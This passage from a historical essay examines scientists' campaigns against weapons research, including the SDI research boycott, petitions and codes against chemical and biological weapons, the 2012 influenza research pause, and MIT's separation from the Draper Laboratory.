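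William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, ran a less reliable poll the same spring. He wrote to all 1,505 National Academy of Sciences members living in the United States, and about a third replied, 461 against SDI and 20 for it. His letter began by calling SDI "doomed to failure", which probably discouraged its supporters from answering. A later poll of Academy members in relevant fields found that about 80% opposed it, a figure closer to what the random sample of physicists would suggest.

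### Did the boycott threaten academic freedom?

Jack Ruina of MIT, a former head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, had testified with Bethe against parts of Sentinel in 1969 and had deep concerns about SDI. But in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), he urged his colleagues not to press each other to refuse SDI money. Professors judge one another's work when they decide on grants, publications and promotions, and he feared they would begin to judge it by its political cause as well as its quality. He called this "inimical to the fragile academic enterprise".

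The organisers thought SDI was the greater danger to academic freedom. Peter Meyers, a Princeton physicist who had circulated the pledge, had answered an earlier critic in 1985 in *Letters to the Editor. SDI and scientific research*, by Hirsch and Meyers. He wrote that the signatories wanted to avoid the militarisation of campus research precisely because they were concerned about free inquiry. The biologist Philip Siekevitz, who was not an organiser, replied to Ruina directly in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*. He agreed that organised pressure could harm universities but pointed out that research money itself results from political pressure.

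There was evidence of pressure on researchers from both sides. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told senators in July 1985 that he did not want to give money to researchers who were outspoken against the department's aims, "even for basic research". No organiser of the boycott had comparable power over a colleague's funding. But when 53 people in an academic department of 73 have signed a public pledge, everyone can work out who the other 20 are, and a young researcher may depend on the 53 for promotion. The organisers could have reduced that pressure by publishing only national totals. They did leave the choice to individuals. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell had wanted to ban its research from the campus, but they dropped the idea.

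### What cut the budget

On 29 October 1987 a spokesman for SDI said that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact", because the programme had plenty of capable people. A year earlier its director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, had said that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that the signatories included many people he would have liked to have on his side. The two statements are compatible, because the spokesman was talking about staff and Abrahamson was talking about political support, which was the organisers' target. The contracts support the spokesman's claim about staff.

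Congress cut SDI's budget. Physics Today compiled most of the figures below, which are in billions of dollars and include the Department of Energy's share of the work. Congress voted the 1988 appropriation later.

| Fiscal year | Planned before Reagan's speech | Requested | Appropriated | Cut from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 19% |
| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 22% |
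| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 35% |
| 1988 | 3.14 | 5.70 | about 3.9 | about 32% |

From 1985 to 1987 the administration asked for about $5 billion more than the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before the speech. Congress approved about $1.9 billion of that. But Congress had cut the 1985 request by 19% in the autumn of 1984, months before anyone wrote the pledge, so the boycott cannot explain all of the later cuts.

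Congress made a much larger cut to SDI's budget request for 1987, the first it considered after the pledge had spread. If it had cut the request by 22%, as it did the year before, SDI would have received about $660 million more. That is a generous estimate of the boycott's possible effect on that budget, because other things happened between the two votes. A December 1985 law required Congress to reduce the deficit, the *Challenger* disaster grounded the space shuttle in January 1986, and in May 49 senators complained in a letter that SDI's budget was growing faster than its technology. Their complaint matched what the scientists had been saying, but the senators had also heard it from their own staff and from scientists working on SDI.

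Congressional aides disagreed about how much the boycott mattered. Steve Nadis reported in Science for the People that some called it the biggest event so far in the debate over SDI, while another said he could not separate it from the stream of critical statements by other scientists. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who worked to cut the programme, said the scientists "tore the veil of hype" from it. The boycott probably contributed to the 1987 cut, mainly by making doubt about SDI look like the normal view among scientists, but it almost certainly accounted for much less than $660 million of the cut.

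In 1983 the American Physical Society commissioned a study of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams. It appeared in April 1987, too late to affect the 1987 budget. The panel, led by Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, had access to secret information. It found that all the candidate weapons needed to become at least 100 times better in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. It concluded that researchers would need a decade or more just to learn whether such weapons could work.

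Supporters of SDI attacked the study at once. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, criticised it before a group of congressmen in May 1987 and later insisted in *The APS Report* that its flaws remained. Teller complained that the society had refused to publish a reply from SDI's own researchers alongside it. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the findings cast doubt on plans to deploy a simple version of SDI quickly. But the study did not visibly deepen the budget cuts, since Congress cut a slightly smaller share of the 1988 request than of the previous one. By then SDI's managers had also shifted money from lasers to interceptors, which the panel had not studied.

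Arms talks gave Congress reasons both to cut SDI and to fund it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Some legislators concluded that SDI was blocking an agreement, while others thought it had pushed Gorbachev to negotiate and wanted to keep funding it. The administration also annoyed Congress by reinterpreting the 1972 treaty to allow more testing. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* (1987) listed that dispute and SDI's declining technical credibility as reasons for the budget cuts.

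The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI before the Clinton administration replaced it in 1993, but never put a working missile defence in orbit. The technology had not matured, and the Soviet Union, whose missiles SDI was meant to stop, had broken up in 1991. The Pentagon then concentrated on ground-based interceptors to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Garwin (2000) opposed that plan too, arguing that even a poor country could build countermeasures. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and began installing the interceptors in Alaska in 2004. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence that includes interceptors in space.

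## Biologists, chemists and the weapons made from their fields

The managers of Star Wars couldn't recruit some of the physicists they wanted, but states that developed biological weapons seldom had trouble finding scientists. Guillemin writes in *Can Scientific Codes of Conduct Deter Bioweapons?* that France, Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of microbiologists in secret programmes during the twentieth century. Every programme depended on capable scientists, and very few of them renounced the work.

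Guillemin attributes this largely to isolation. The scientists lived and worked in closed communities where no outsider could criticise them. They saw themselves as patriots in wartime and as dedicated government employees in peacetime. At the main Japanese centre in occupied Manchuria, doctors from the best medical schools lived comfortably near the prisons that supplied Chinese captives for their experiments. Decades later, some said they had not felt they were doing anything bad.

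Some scientists also supported chemical and biological weapons openly. The American Chemical Society lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons in war, and the United States did not ratify it for half a century. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel wrote in 1974 that army generals had campaigned in 1959 for more money for the weapons, often in speeches that the society sponsored (*Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, in *Advice and Dissent*). The same year, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended more research on both kinds of weapon. Bridger adds that George Kistiakowsky, one of the advisers who later testified against missile defence, criticised the Navy and Air Force for not requesting money for ways to deliver these weapons. By 1964 the United States was spending $300 million a year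 on chemical and biological weapons, more than three times as much as when Kennedy took office.

### The petition to President Johnson

In the early 1940s Arthur Galston, a botany student at the University of Illinois, was trying to make soybeans flower sooner when he noticed that too much of the chemical he was using made their leaves fall off. Army researchers used his thesis as a model for their own work on defoliants. According to Bridger, Galston found out only in 1946, when two of the researchers visited him. He could not have refused to contribute because he did not know his thesis was being used. By 1966 American aircraft were spraying herbicides on about a million acres of South Vietnam a year to strip forest cover and destroy crops.

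Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, came to the subject in the summer of 1963 while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The job let him read secret files and tour Fort Detrick, the army's biological warfare centre in Maryland. He wrote a critical report, and officials filed it away. He had included secret information to give the report authority, but later thought this had weakened it by limiting who could read it.

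For three years Meselson avoided publicity because he feared that criticism of the American programme would interest other countries in such weapons. The spraying in Vietnam changed his mind. Other scientists were already protesting, and in January 1966 a group of 29 from the Boston area called the use of these weapons immoral, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Scientists Attack Use of Chemical*. Meselson and his Harvard colleague John Edsall then drafted a petition that called for a high-level review of policy, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise that the United States would never use chemical or biological weapons first.

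The organisers approached prominent moderates first, reasoning that more liberal scientists would follow. Twenty-two well-known scientists launched the petition in September 1966, and about 5,000 had signed by the time the organisers delivered it to the White House on 14 February 1967. The signatories included 17 Nobel laureates and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences, according to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*. In a covering letter, Bloch, Bloch and colleagues (1967) also asked President Johnson to join the Geneva Protocol, which his diplomats had just supported at the United Nations.

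The petition did not require its signatories to give anything up. A year later, 428 French and Japanese scientists went further and urged American researchers to stop all work on such weapons. They called the research "a grave violation of professional ethics", according to NZPA-Reuter's *American Research*.

Primack and von Hippel say that Johnson seems to have ignored the petition, though his staff did not. Meselson CBW Archive's *Petition to President Johnson* lists three White House memoranda about it from the following eleven days. But the policy stayed the same, and the Pentagon began its own review, then abandoned it. The petition still helped make chemical and biological weapons a public issue, and critical articles and books followed. The subject drew far more attention after March 1968, when nerve gas drifted from an army test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The army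 took fourteen months to admit everything.

### Fort Detrick's advisers and the Pennsylvania contracts

Since the 1950s the American Society for Microbiology had maintained a committee to advise Fort Detrick. Critics thought the committee implied that the whole profession approved of biological warfare, while defenders considered advising the army an ordinary service to the country. The society's leaders dissolved the committee in 1968, over the objections of many members. The president at the time was Salvador Luria, an MIT biologist who opposed the Vietnam War. Fort Detrick lost an endorsement but probably little expertise, because it had its own staff and could still hire any microbiologist willing to advise it.

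The University of Pennsylvania had secret contracts with the army and air force to study chemical and biological weapons. After students and professors exposed the contracts in 1965, administrators defended the work and then proposed moving it to a nearby research park in which the university held shares. Students staged a sit-in in April 1967, and some professors planned to wear gas masks to graduation. The trustees gave up the contracts that May. The protests, part of one of several such campus disputes, ended the work at Pennsylvania, but the army could continue it in its own laboratories or hire other contractors.

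### The Herbicide Assessment Commission

In June 1966 E. W. Pfeiffer, a zoologist at the University of Montana, asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, to study the effects of herbicide spraying on Vietnam. For the next two and a half years, the society asked others to do the study instead.

The AAAS wrote to the secretary of defense, whose research director replied that qualified scientists expected no serious harm. The Pentagon paid a research institute to review existing research on herbicides. The institute's 369-page report drew on 1,500 references, but a National Academy panel concluded that the literature contained little about ecological effects, which was why Pfeiffer had proposed a study. The AAAS then recommended that the United Nations investigate, without result. In December 1968 the AAAS council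 called for a field study, by which time American aircraft had sprayed another three million acres.

Pfeiffer went to Vietnam himself in March 1969 with another zoologist. That December the AAAS provided $50,000 for a Herbicide Assessment Commission and asked Meselson to organise it. He and three colleagues spent five weeks in South Vietnam in 1970. The Pentagon refused to tell them where and when aircraft had sprayed, but the South Vietnamese prime minister gave them a letter of introduction, and his army then ordered helicopters for them from the US Army.

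The commission found that aircraft had sprayed about half of the country's coastal mangrove forests, a fifth of its mature hardwood forest, and much of the highland cropland that about a million people depended on for food. It found some signs that stillbirths had increased but considered the evidence inconclusive because of the disruption of the war. Newspapers widely reprinted Meselson's photographs of mangroves still dead years after spraying, which were probably the most influential evidence.

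The scientists briefed the White House in mid-December 1970. On 26 December, days before they presented their findings in public, the White House announced that it would phase out herbicides in Vietnam. The timing suggests that officials wanted to get ahead of the report. But the army no longer valued herbicides much. The Pentagon had suspended Agent Orange, the most widely used herbicide, in April 1970, after a government-funded study linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in animals. The American commander and the ambassador in Saigon had jointly asked for permission to stop destroying crops. When the army later surveyed officers who had seen the results of defoliation, on average they rated its military value as slight. The commission probably ended the spraying months sooner than it would have ended otherwise. If the AAAS had acted on Pfeiffer's request in 1966, its evidence would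 have arrived before most of the spraying.

### Meselson and Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The army destroyed its biological stockpile over the next few years. No other decision in the history of scientists' campaigns against weapons went so far, because the United States gave up an entire class of weapons it already had, without waiting for another country to do the same.

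Meselson had unusual access through Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who had been his neighbour in Cambridge. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the two met by chance at an airport when Kissinger was looking into the subject. Meselson wrote papers on the disputed questions, testified to a closed Senate hearing and helped organise a conference. Primack and von Hippel write that he took no direct part in the government's review, but the historians Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan say he sat on the science advisers' panel that contributed to it.

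His practical arguments suited a president who cared about military power. Biological weapons act too slowly to decide a battle. They are also cheap, so a country with a huge nuclear arsenal has nothing to gain by showing smaller countries or terrorists how to kill on the same scale. And the United States could already deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons.

Many officials had reached similar conclusions without him. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, thought the weapons had little value and had requested the review himself. According to the Nixon Foundation, the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that they were unnecessary, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that secret American field trials had nevertheless shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that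 Nixon wanted to mislead poorer countries into thinking such weapons were not worth having.

Nixon also had political reasons for ending the programme. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had expanded it, so he could end it without embarrassing his own party. A Senate committee had voted in the summer of 1969 to remove all money for offensive weapons. By ending the programme, Nixon could answer some of the criticism of chemical warfare in Vietnam while he continued to use herbicides and tear gas there.

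Meselson's influence is easier to see in Nixon's later decision about toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon's announcement had not made clear whether it covered them. His advisers gave him three options: keep them, keep only those that chemists could make artificially, or give them all up. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper arguing for the third option, and Nixon chose it in February. Primack and von Hippel say that this went further than any government adviser had recommended, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says that Nixon chose it because of Meselson alone. Other historians disagree about which officials supported a full ban, so Meselson may have had more allies than these accounts suggest.

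Without Meselson and the petition, Nixon would probably still have given up biological weapons eventually, because he had little to lose by doing so. But nobody outside the army had seriously reviewed the policy before Meselson did in 1963, and by 1969 the campaigners had made it an issue that could win a president credit. The campaigners probably affected when Nixon acted and how much he renounced.

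### The secret Soviet programme

The American decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors, but according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had run an offensive programme from the start. The treaty did not provide for inspections.

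Soviet scientists promoted biological weapons research as well as carrying it out. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the country's leaders that they needed weapons based on the new genetics. The state then set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian biotechnology organisation. Guillemin quotes the memoirs of Igor Domaradskij, a senior microbiologist at one of these institutes. When managers disrupted his work on a more dangerous microbe, he complained that his "efforts went for nothing", but he did not dwell on what the military wanted it for.

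The programme also offered money and modern equipment to a field that had suffered badly under Stalin, when the state suppressed genetics. A Soviet biologist who refused could expect a poorer laboratory or a ruined career, and could not appeal to the press or a legislature, both of which Meselson had used.

Guillemin writes that none of the scientists in the century's secret programmes became whistle-blowers, but two defectors did reveal the Soviet programme to the West. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to intelligence officers. The British and American governments used his information to press the Soviet leaders in private. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, followed him to the West in 1992. They probably did more to expose the programme than any code or petition, but they spoke only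 after years of building it.

American scientists' success in their own country had no visible effect on their Soviet counterparts, who continued their weapons work. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick, and without inspections they could not check. The United States gave up little security, since it still had nuclear weapons.

Western scientists also misjudged the evidence. In 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible in the 1980s, but in 1992 he led a team to the city, with Guillemin among its members, and they concluded that the outbreak had come from a military laboratory. He had stronger evidence about "yellow rain", which American officials called a Soviet toxin weapon used in Southeast Asia. He and his colleagues showed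 that it was most likely bee droppings.

### The pledge against military biology

The Reagan administration cited both episodes when it asked for more money for biological defence. The treaty allows defensive research, but critics argued that this research produces much of the knowledge an attacker would need. In November 1987 the Committee for Responsible Genetics, a Boston campaign group, began circulating a pledge among biologists and chemists. Signatories promised "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents.

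Science for the People reported early in 1988 that more than 200 scientists had signed the pledge, compared with about 7,000 Americans for the Star Wars pledge. The historian Susan Wright, who worked with the campaign, wrote in the same issue that Pentagon spending on research and development for chemical warfare and biological defence would reach $220 million, about five times the 1980 level. More than 100 university and company laboratories were taking part.

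The wording also left much to signatories' own judgement. A biologist who accepted army money to develop a vaccine could honestly say that the work would not further a weapon. The Star Wars pledge, by contrast, had ruled out money from a named programme, so anyone could tell whether a signatory had broken it. Tom Eisner, a biologist at Cornell, applied a stricter rule of his own and turned down a university grant because the money came from the army, although his research had no military use.

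Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who helped start the pledge, described how hard it was to refuse military money. His department needed funding for a new undergraduate programme in biotechnology, and the university administration suggested asking the Navy. After hours of debate, most of the professors present voted against it. At a second meeting the chairman warned them that the administration would hold a refusal against the department in its next budget, and they reversed the vote. A personal pledge offered no protection against pressure from their own university. King doubted that many biologists would choose to work on weapons. He expected them to take military money for basic research, come to depend on it and gradually let it influence what they studied.

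The campaigners achieved more through the law. In 1985 another group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, won a court ruling that halted construction of an army laboratory in Utah for testing dangerous microbes until the army had studied the environmental risks. The Committee for Responsible Genetics lobbied for a bill to extend the treaty's ban to private citizens and companies, and Congress passed such a law in 1990.

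### Codes of conduct for biologists and chemists

Governments became interested in codes of conduct after failing to agree on inspections. In July 2001 the United States withdrew from almost seven years of talks on adding compliance measures to the Biological Weapons Convention. It instead proposed nine voluntary measures, most of which each country would carry out through its own laws, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. The treaty's members then spent part of 2005 discussing codes of conduct for scientists.

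That December the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, published principles for such codes, and 68 academies endorsed them. Under the principles, scientists should consider the harm their research might do, work safely, teach others about the treaty and report violations to the authorities. Guillemin welcomed the principles as a way to make biologists think about the subject, but she objected to making scientists responsible for a problem that governments had declined to solve by treaty. The duty to report also depends on honest authorities, since a Soviet biologist who followed it would have reported the weapons programme to the government that ran it.

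Few biologists seem to have known the rules they were supposed to uphold. Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, British researchers who held seminars for life scientists in many countries from 2004, found that most participants knew little about the treaty and had rarely considered that someone might misuse their work. A survey of AAAS members published in 2009 was more encouraging. About 15% of the biologists who answered said they had changed their work because of worries about misuse, for example by avoiding an experiment or a collaboration. But most of those invited did not reply, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. The survey also could not show whether a code had influenced the biologists who made changes or whether they would have been careful anyway.

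Written procedures do not guarantee compliance. American institutions that receive federal money for genetic engineering must have committees to review the safety of the work, a system that grew out of the 1975 Asilomar conference. When the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, asked for the committees' minutes in 2004, it found that many committees rarely met or could not produce useful records.

Chemists adopted a similar text in 2015. Experts from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the 1993 treaty banning those weapons. The guidelines say that chemists should use their knowledge to benefit people and the environment, and they recommend teaching students about misuse. They are meant to help others write their own codes and contain no penalties. In 2016 the American Chemical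 Society, which had once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, helped chemists from several countries turn the guidelines into a shorter code.

There is little evidence that the guidelines have changed anyone's decisions, and they did not stop chemists from working for governments that wanted chemical weapons. In April 2017, after a nerve gas attack in Syria, the United States imposed sanctions on 271 employees of the Syrian government's research centre, citing their expertise in chemistry or their support for its weapons programme. A code is not enough to let chemists speak out safely under such a government. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in 1992 that his country was still developing new nerve agents, and the authorities jailed and prosecuted him before dropping the case in 1994.

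The chemical weapons treaty also has inspectors, which the biological weapons treaty lacks. By the time the chemists wrote their guidelines, those inspectors had confirmed the destruction of about nine-tenths of the world's declared chemical weapons. A code of conduct may help train people to respect such a treaty, but it cannot replace inspections.

### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, produced versions of a deadly bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. The US government had paid for much of the work, which was meant to help researchers learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments.

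On 20 January 2012 the leaders of both teams and other influenza researchers, 39 people in all, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause, and it lasted a year. No signatory is known to have broken it. The pause was much easier to keep than a permanent pledge because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and they had promised to stop only for a short time. They also had reason to fear that governments would act if they did not stop.

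The researchers' voluntary pause covered new experiments but not publication of the results that had caused the dispute. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared within months. The Dutch government insisted that its researchers obtain an export licence before publishing, and they applied under protest. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, but said that colleagues should wait if their governments had not yet decided on conditions for the work. That included anyone with American funding, so the US government decided when many of the scientists could start again.

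Official rules then replaced the voluntary ones:

- In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other dangerous viruses more harmful or more contagious.
- In December 2017 it lifted the ban and introduced a review of such proposals before they received money. Officials sent only a handful of projects through it.
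- In May 2024 it issued a broader policy, under which researchers would identify risky experiments themselves and their institutions and funding agencies would check them. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 federal policy on risky biological research was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that could make a microbe or toxin considerably more harmful, until a new policy was ready. It also ended American funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Researchers who broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects.

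The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy. They missed that deadline in September 2025. At the start of 2026, the suspension was still in force, and American researchers had no final rules on which experiments it covered.

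## American universities and classified research

The University of Pennsylvania and other American universities gave up secret military contracts during the Vietnam War. MIT and Stanford had far more of these contracts than Pennsylvania, and in 1969 protesters pushed both to decide whether to keep the laboratories that did the work. Stanford ended classified research on campus and sold its research institute. MIT gave up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, but kept another that worked on radar and missile defence. The laboratories that left continued their military work, and there is no sign that separating them from the universities delayed any missile.

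### MIT's two special laboratories

The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s. It became the leading centre for inertial guidance, which steers a missile without any signal from outside. Accelerometers measure changes in the missile's speed, gyroscopes track its direction, and a computer adds up the changes to work out its position. An enemy can't jam such a system, but its errors build up. If the measured speed is wrong by one metre per second when the engines stop, the warhead can land more than a kilometre from its target.

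By 1968 the laboratory employed about 1,900 people, all with security clearance. Bridger's figures for its 1967 spending add up to about $53 million. More than half its money came from the Department of Defense, and much of the rest came from NASA, because it also designed the system that guided the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Its most disputed project was guidance for Poseidon, a submarine missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. Opponents wanted to stop these multiple warheads, called MIRVs, before the United States finished testing them. Satellites can be used to count missiles but not the warheads each one carries, so a later ban would be hard to check.

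MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on air defence, and later housed it in the suburb of Lexington. By the late 1960s the Pentagon supplied 98% of its money. Its staff studied how to tell warheads from decoys by radar. They had also designed a radar to detect people moving through jungle, which the army used to protect a camp in Vietnam.

Time's *Universities* reported in 1969 that MIT received $108 million a year from the Pentagon, more than any other American university. Only $17 million of that paid for research on campus, and most of that research was not secret. The argument was therefore mainly about the two laboratories.

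### The research stoppage of 4 March 1969

The protest began at a dinner in late 1968, when several physics graduate students wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war ended. They settled on a one-day stoppage. Professors joined them, but the two groups quarrelled over how radical to be and formed separate organisations. Most of the students were in the Science Action Coordinating Committee, and most of the professors were in the Union of Concerned Scientists.

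Forty-eight professors sponsored a statement asking colleagues to stop research on 4 March and spend the day discussing how to turn science from weapons towards environmental and social problems. Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost and a former presidential science adviser, doubted that a single day would achieve much.

The talks often filled a 1,200-seat hall, but MIT's student newspaper reported that work went on about as normal in most laboratories. Murray Eden, an electrical engineer who took part, wrote in his introduction to the published proceedings, Allen's *March 4* (1970), that even if all basic research stopped, the industries supplying the war would not be affected in the short run, though the government might be embarrassed.

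The stoppage created organisations that outlasted it, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which commissioned the poll of physicists about Star Wars in the 1980s. The students turned their attention to the special laboratories and in April 1969 demanded that MIT halt all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused but appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of the management school, to review both laboratories.

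### The Pounds panel

The panel had 22 members, including students, professors, laboratory staff and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who flew in weekly from Oxford. It had to consider whether the Navy could do without MIT. Witnesses from the Instrumentation Laboratory said that if they stopped, General Electric and Raytheon would finish the MIRV guidance at a higher cost. George Kistiakowsky, another former presidential adviser, thought Poseidon's guidance would probably be somewhat worse if the laboratory closed. But Roger Woodbury, the laboratory's deputy director, estimated that without its past work, industry might have needed another two decades to make the same advances.

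These views are compatible. In the early 1950s very few people could build an inertial guidance system, so a refusal by Draper's group might have delayed American missiles for years. By 1969 the group had spread its knowledge widely. Companies had sent engineers to work at the laboratory, and Draper said he kept salaries low to encourage his staff to move to industry.

The people who still had rare skills did not want to withhold them. A petition supporting the Poseidon work drew signatures from 236 of the laboratory's employees. Bridger counted 173 individual letters to the panel in favour of the laboratories or the existing arrangements, and 25 against. A union representing 860 employees threatened to go to court if MIT cut back the research.

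The panel advised MIT to keep both laboratories, reduce secrecy and gradually add civilian projects. It wanted a standing committee to review new contracts. It said the laboratories should refuse "the actual development of a prototype weapons system" except in a grave national emergency, but could still do earlier research that might lead to a weapon.

Members disagreed about where to draw that line. All of them thought Poseidon was unsuitable for a university laboratory, but they split over research on vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most defended it because such aircraft might carry passengers between cities. Chomsky expected governments to use them to put down uprisings. He wanted stricter limits, but he also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories so that it could enforce those limits.

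In October 1969 the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the panel's plan. At the same meeting Johnson announced that MIT would not renew the contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense*. MIT's governing body had already ruled out new work on "systems that are intended for operational deployment as military weapons".

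### Why MIT could not convert the laboratory

The plan depended on finding civilian customers. MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had shown that a small group could do this. In 1966 it had $300,000 in military contracts, all for unclassified research on missiles and space. Its staff then looked for other problems involving the flow of liquids and gases, such as smog, desalination and bladder infections. By 1969 its outside funding had doubled, and only 35% came from the military. On those figures, it had gained about $390,000 in civilian funding and lost about $90,000 in military funding.

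The Instrumentation Laboratory would have needed at least $26 million a year to replace its Pentagon money, nearly 70 times what the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had found. Its specialists in missile guidance would also have had to compete with people who already worked on housing or pollution. As Time noted, most of the money would have to come from the federal government, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. Apollo, the laboratory's main civilian project, was also nearing its end.

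Johnson had warned in October that MIT might have to cut its ties if the money did not appear. In early November, demonstrators tried to block the laboratory's doors and police cleared the street. The review committee, which some laboratory staff called the "morals committee", often deadlocked. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, from the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory that had served as the model for conversion, supported separation. He argued that conversion would only make researchers compete harder for scarce civilian money, because the government's priorities had not changed.

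On 20 May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. He said that neither the laboratory nor its sponsors would accept the restriction, and that MIT had no right "to hurt the capability of the laboratory" by continuing to impose it. Few of the student activists liked the result, as many had wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and change its work.

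The protests probably caused the separation. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a report by an MIT faculty committee, records that MIT had considered changing or ending its relationship with the two laboratories in 1956 and 1963 but took no action either time. Without the protests, it would probably have taken no action in 1970 either.

### Draper Laboratory after MIT

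The laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973. It went on designing guidance for each new generation of the Navy's submarine missiles, and the Air Force adopted one of its designs too.

| Missile | Draper's work on guidance | Entered service |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Designed it as part of MIT; first flight in 1968 | 1971 |
| Trident I | Received the job in 1971, after MIT's decision to separate | 1979 |
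| MX (Peacekeeper) | Developed the design, which industry then produced | 1986 |
| Trident II | Began full-scale development in 1983 | 1990 |

Of all the missiles, Trident I was the most likely to be delayed by MIT's rules. *Draper at 25*, a company history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, describes how MIT held up the laboratory's proposal during the trial year because the work might break the new policy. The Navy gave Draper the work anyway in 1971. By then Draper was a separate division with its own board, but MIT still owned it, so engineers began designing guidance for a new nuclear missile inside a university that had ruled out such work. The Pentagon did not approve the Trident programme until September 1971, more than a year after Johnson's announcement, so the hold-up can have delayed the Navy little, if at all.

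The protests also did not stop MIRVs. The Air Force's Minuteman III, the first American missile deployed with them, entered service in 1970 with guidance designed by the aerospace company Autonetics. The United States would therefore have had MIRVs that year even if MIT had closed its laboratory on 4 March 1969.

Draper cut some staff around the time of the separation, then grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s. It could now charge a fee on its contracts and spend the money on its own research. In 1988 it had just over 2,000 full-time employees, about as many as at the height of Apollo. By 1995 it had 1,104, because the Trident II work was finished and military budgets had fallen after the Cold War.

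MIT and the laboratory also stayed close. Bridger quotes the historian Stuart Leslie's judgement that "nothing had changed except on paper". Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* (1980) that a third of Draper's directors had ties to MIT and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research at the laboratory in the previous year. A total of 725 MIT graduate students had completed degrees as Draper Fellows by 1998.

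Opponents of the laboratory could no longer appeal to MIT's president or faculty, so in 1983 they put a proposal on the ballot to make Cambridge a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened Draper's missile work. Draper campaigned against it with money from all over the country, and voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

### Why MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory

MIT decided that Lincoln Laboratory could follow the new policy because it mostly developed and tested techniques, and did not design weapons for deployment. Bridger gives two other reasons. Lincoln was off campus, so MIT could move its remaining secret research there. The laboratory had also earned some credit with opponents of missile defence, because its analysts had told the Pentagon that the Sentinel system would not work well.

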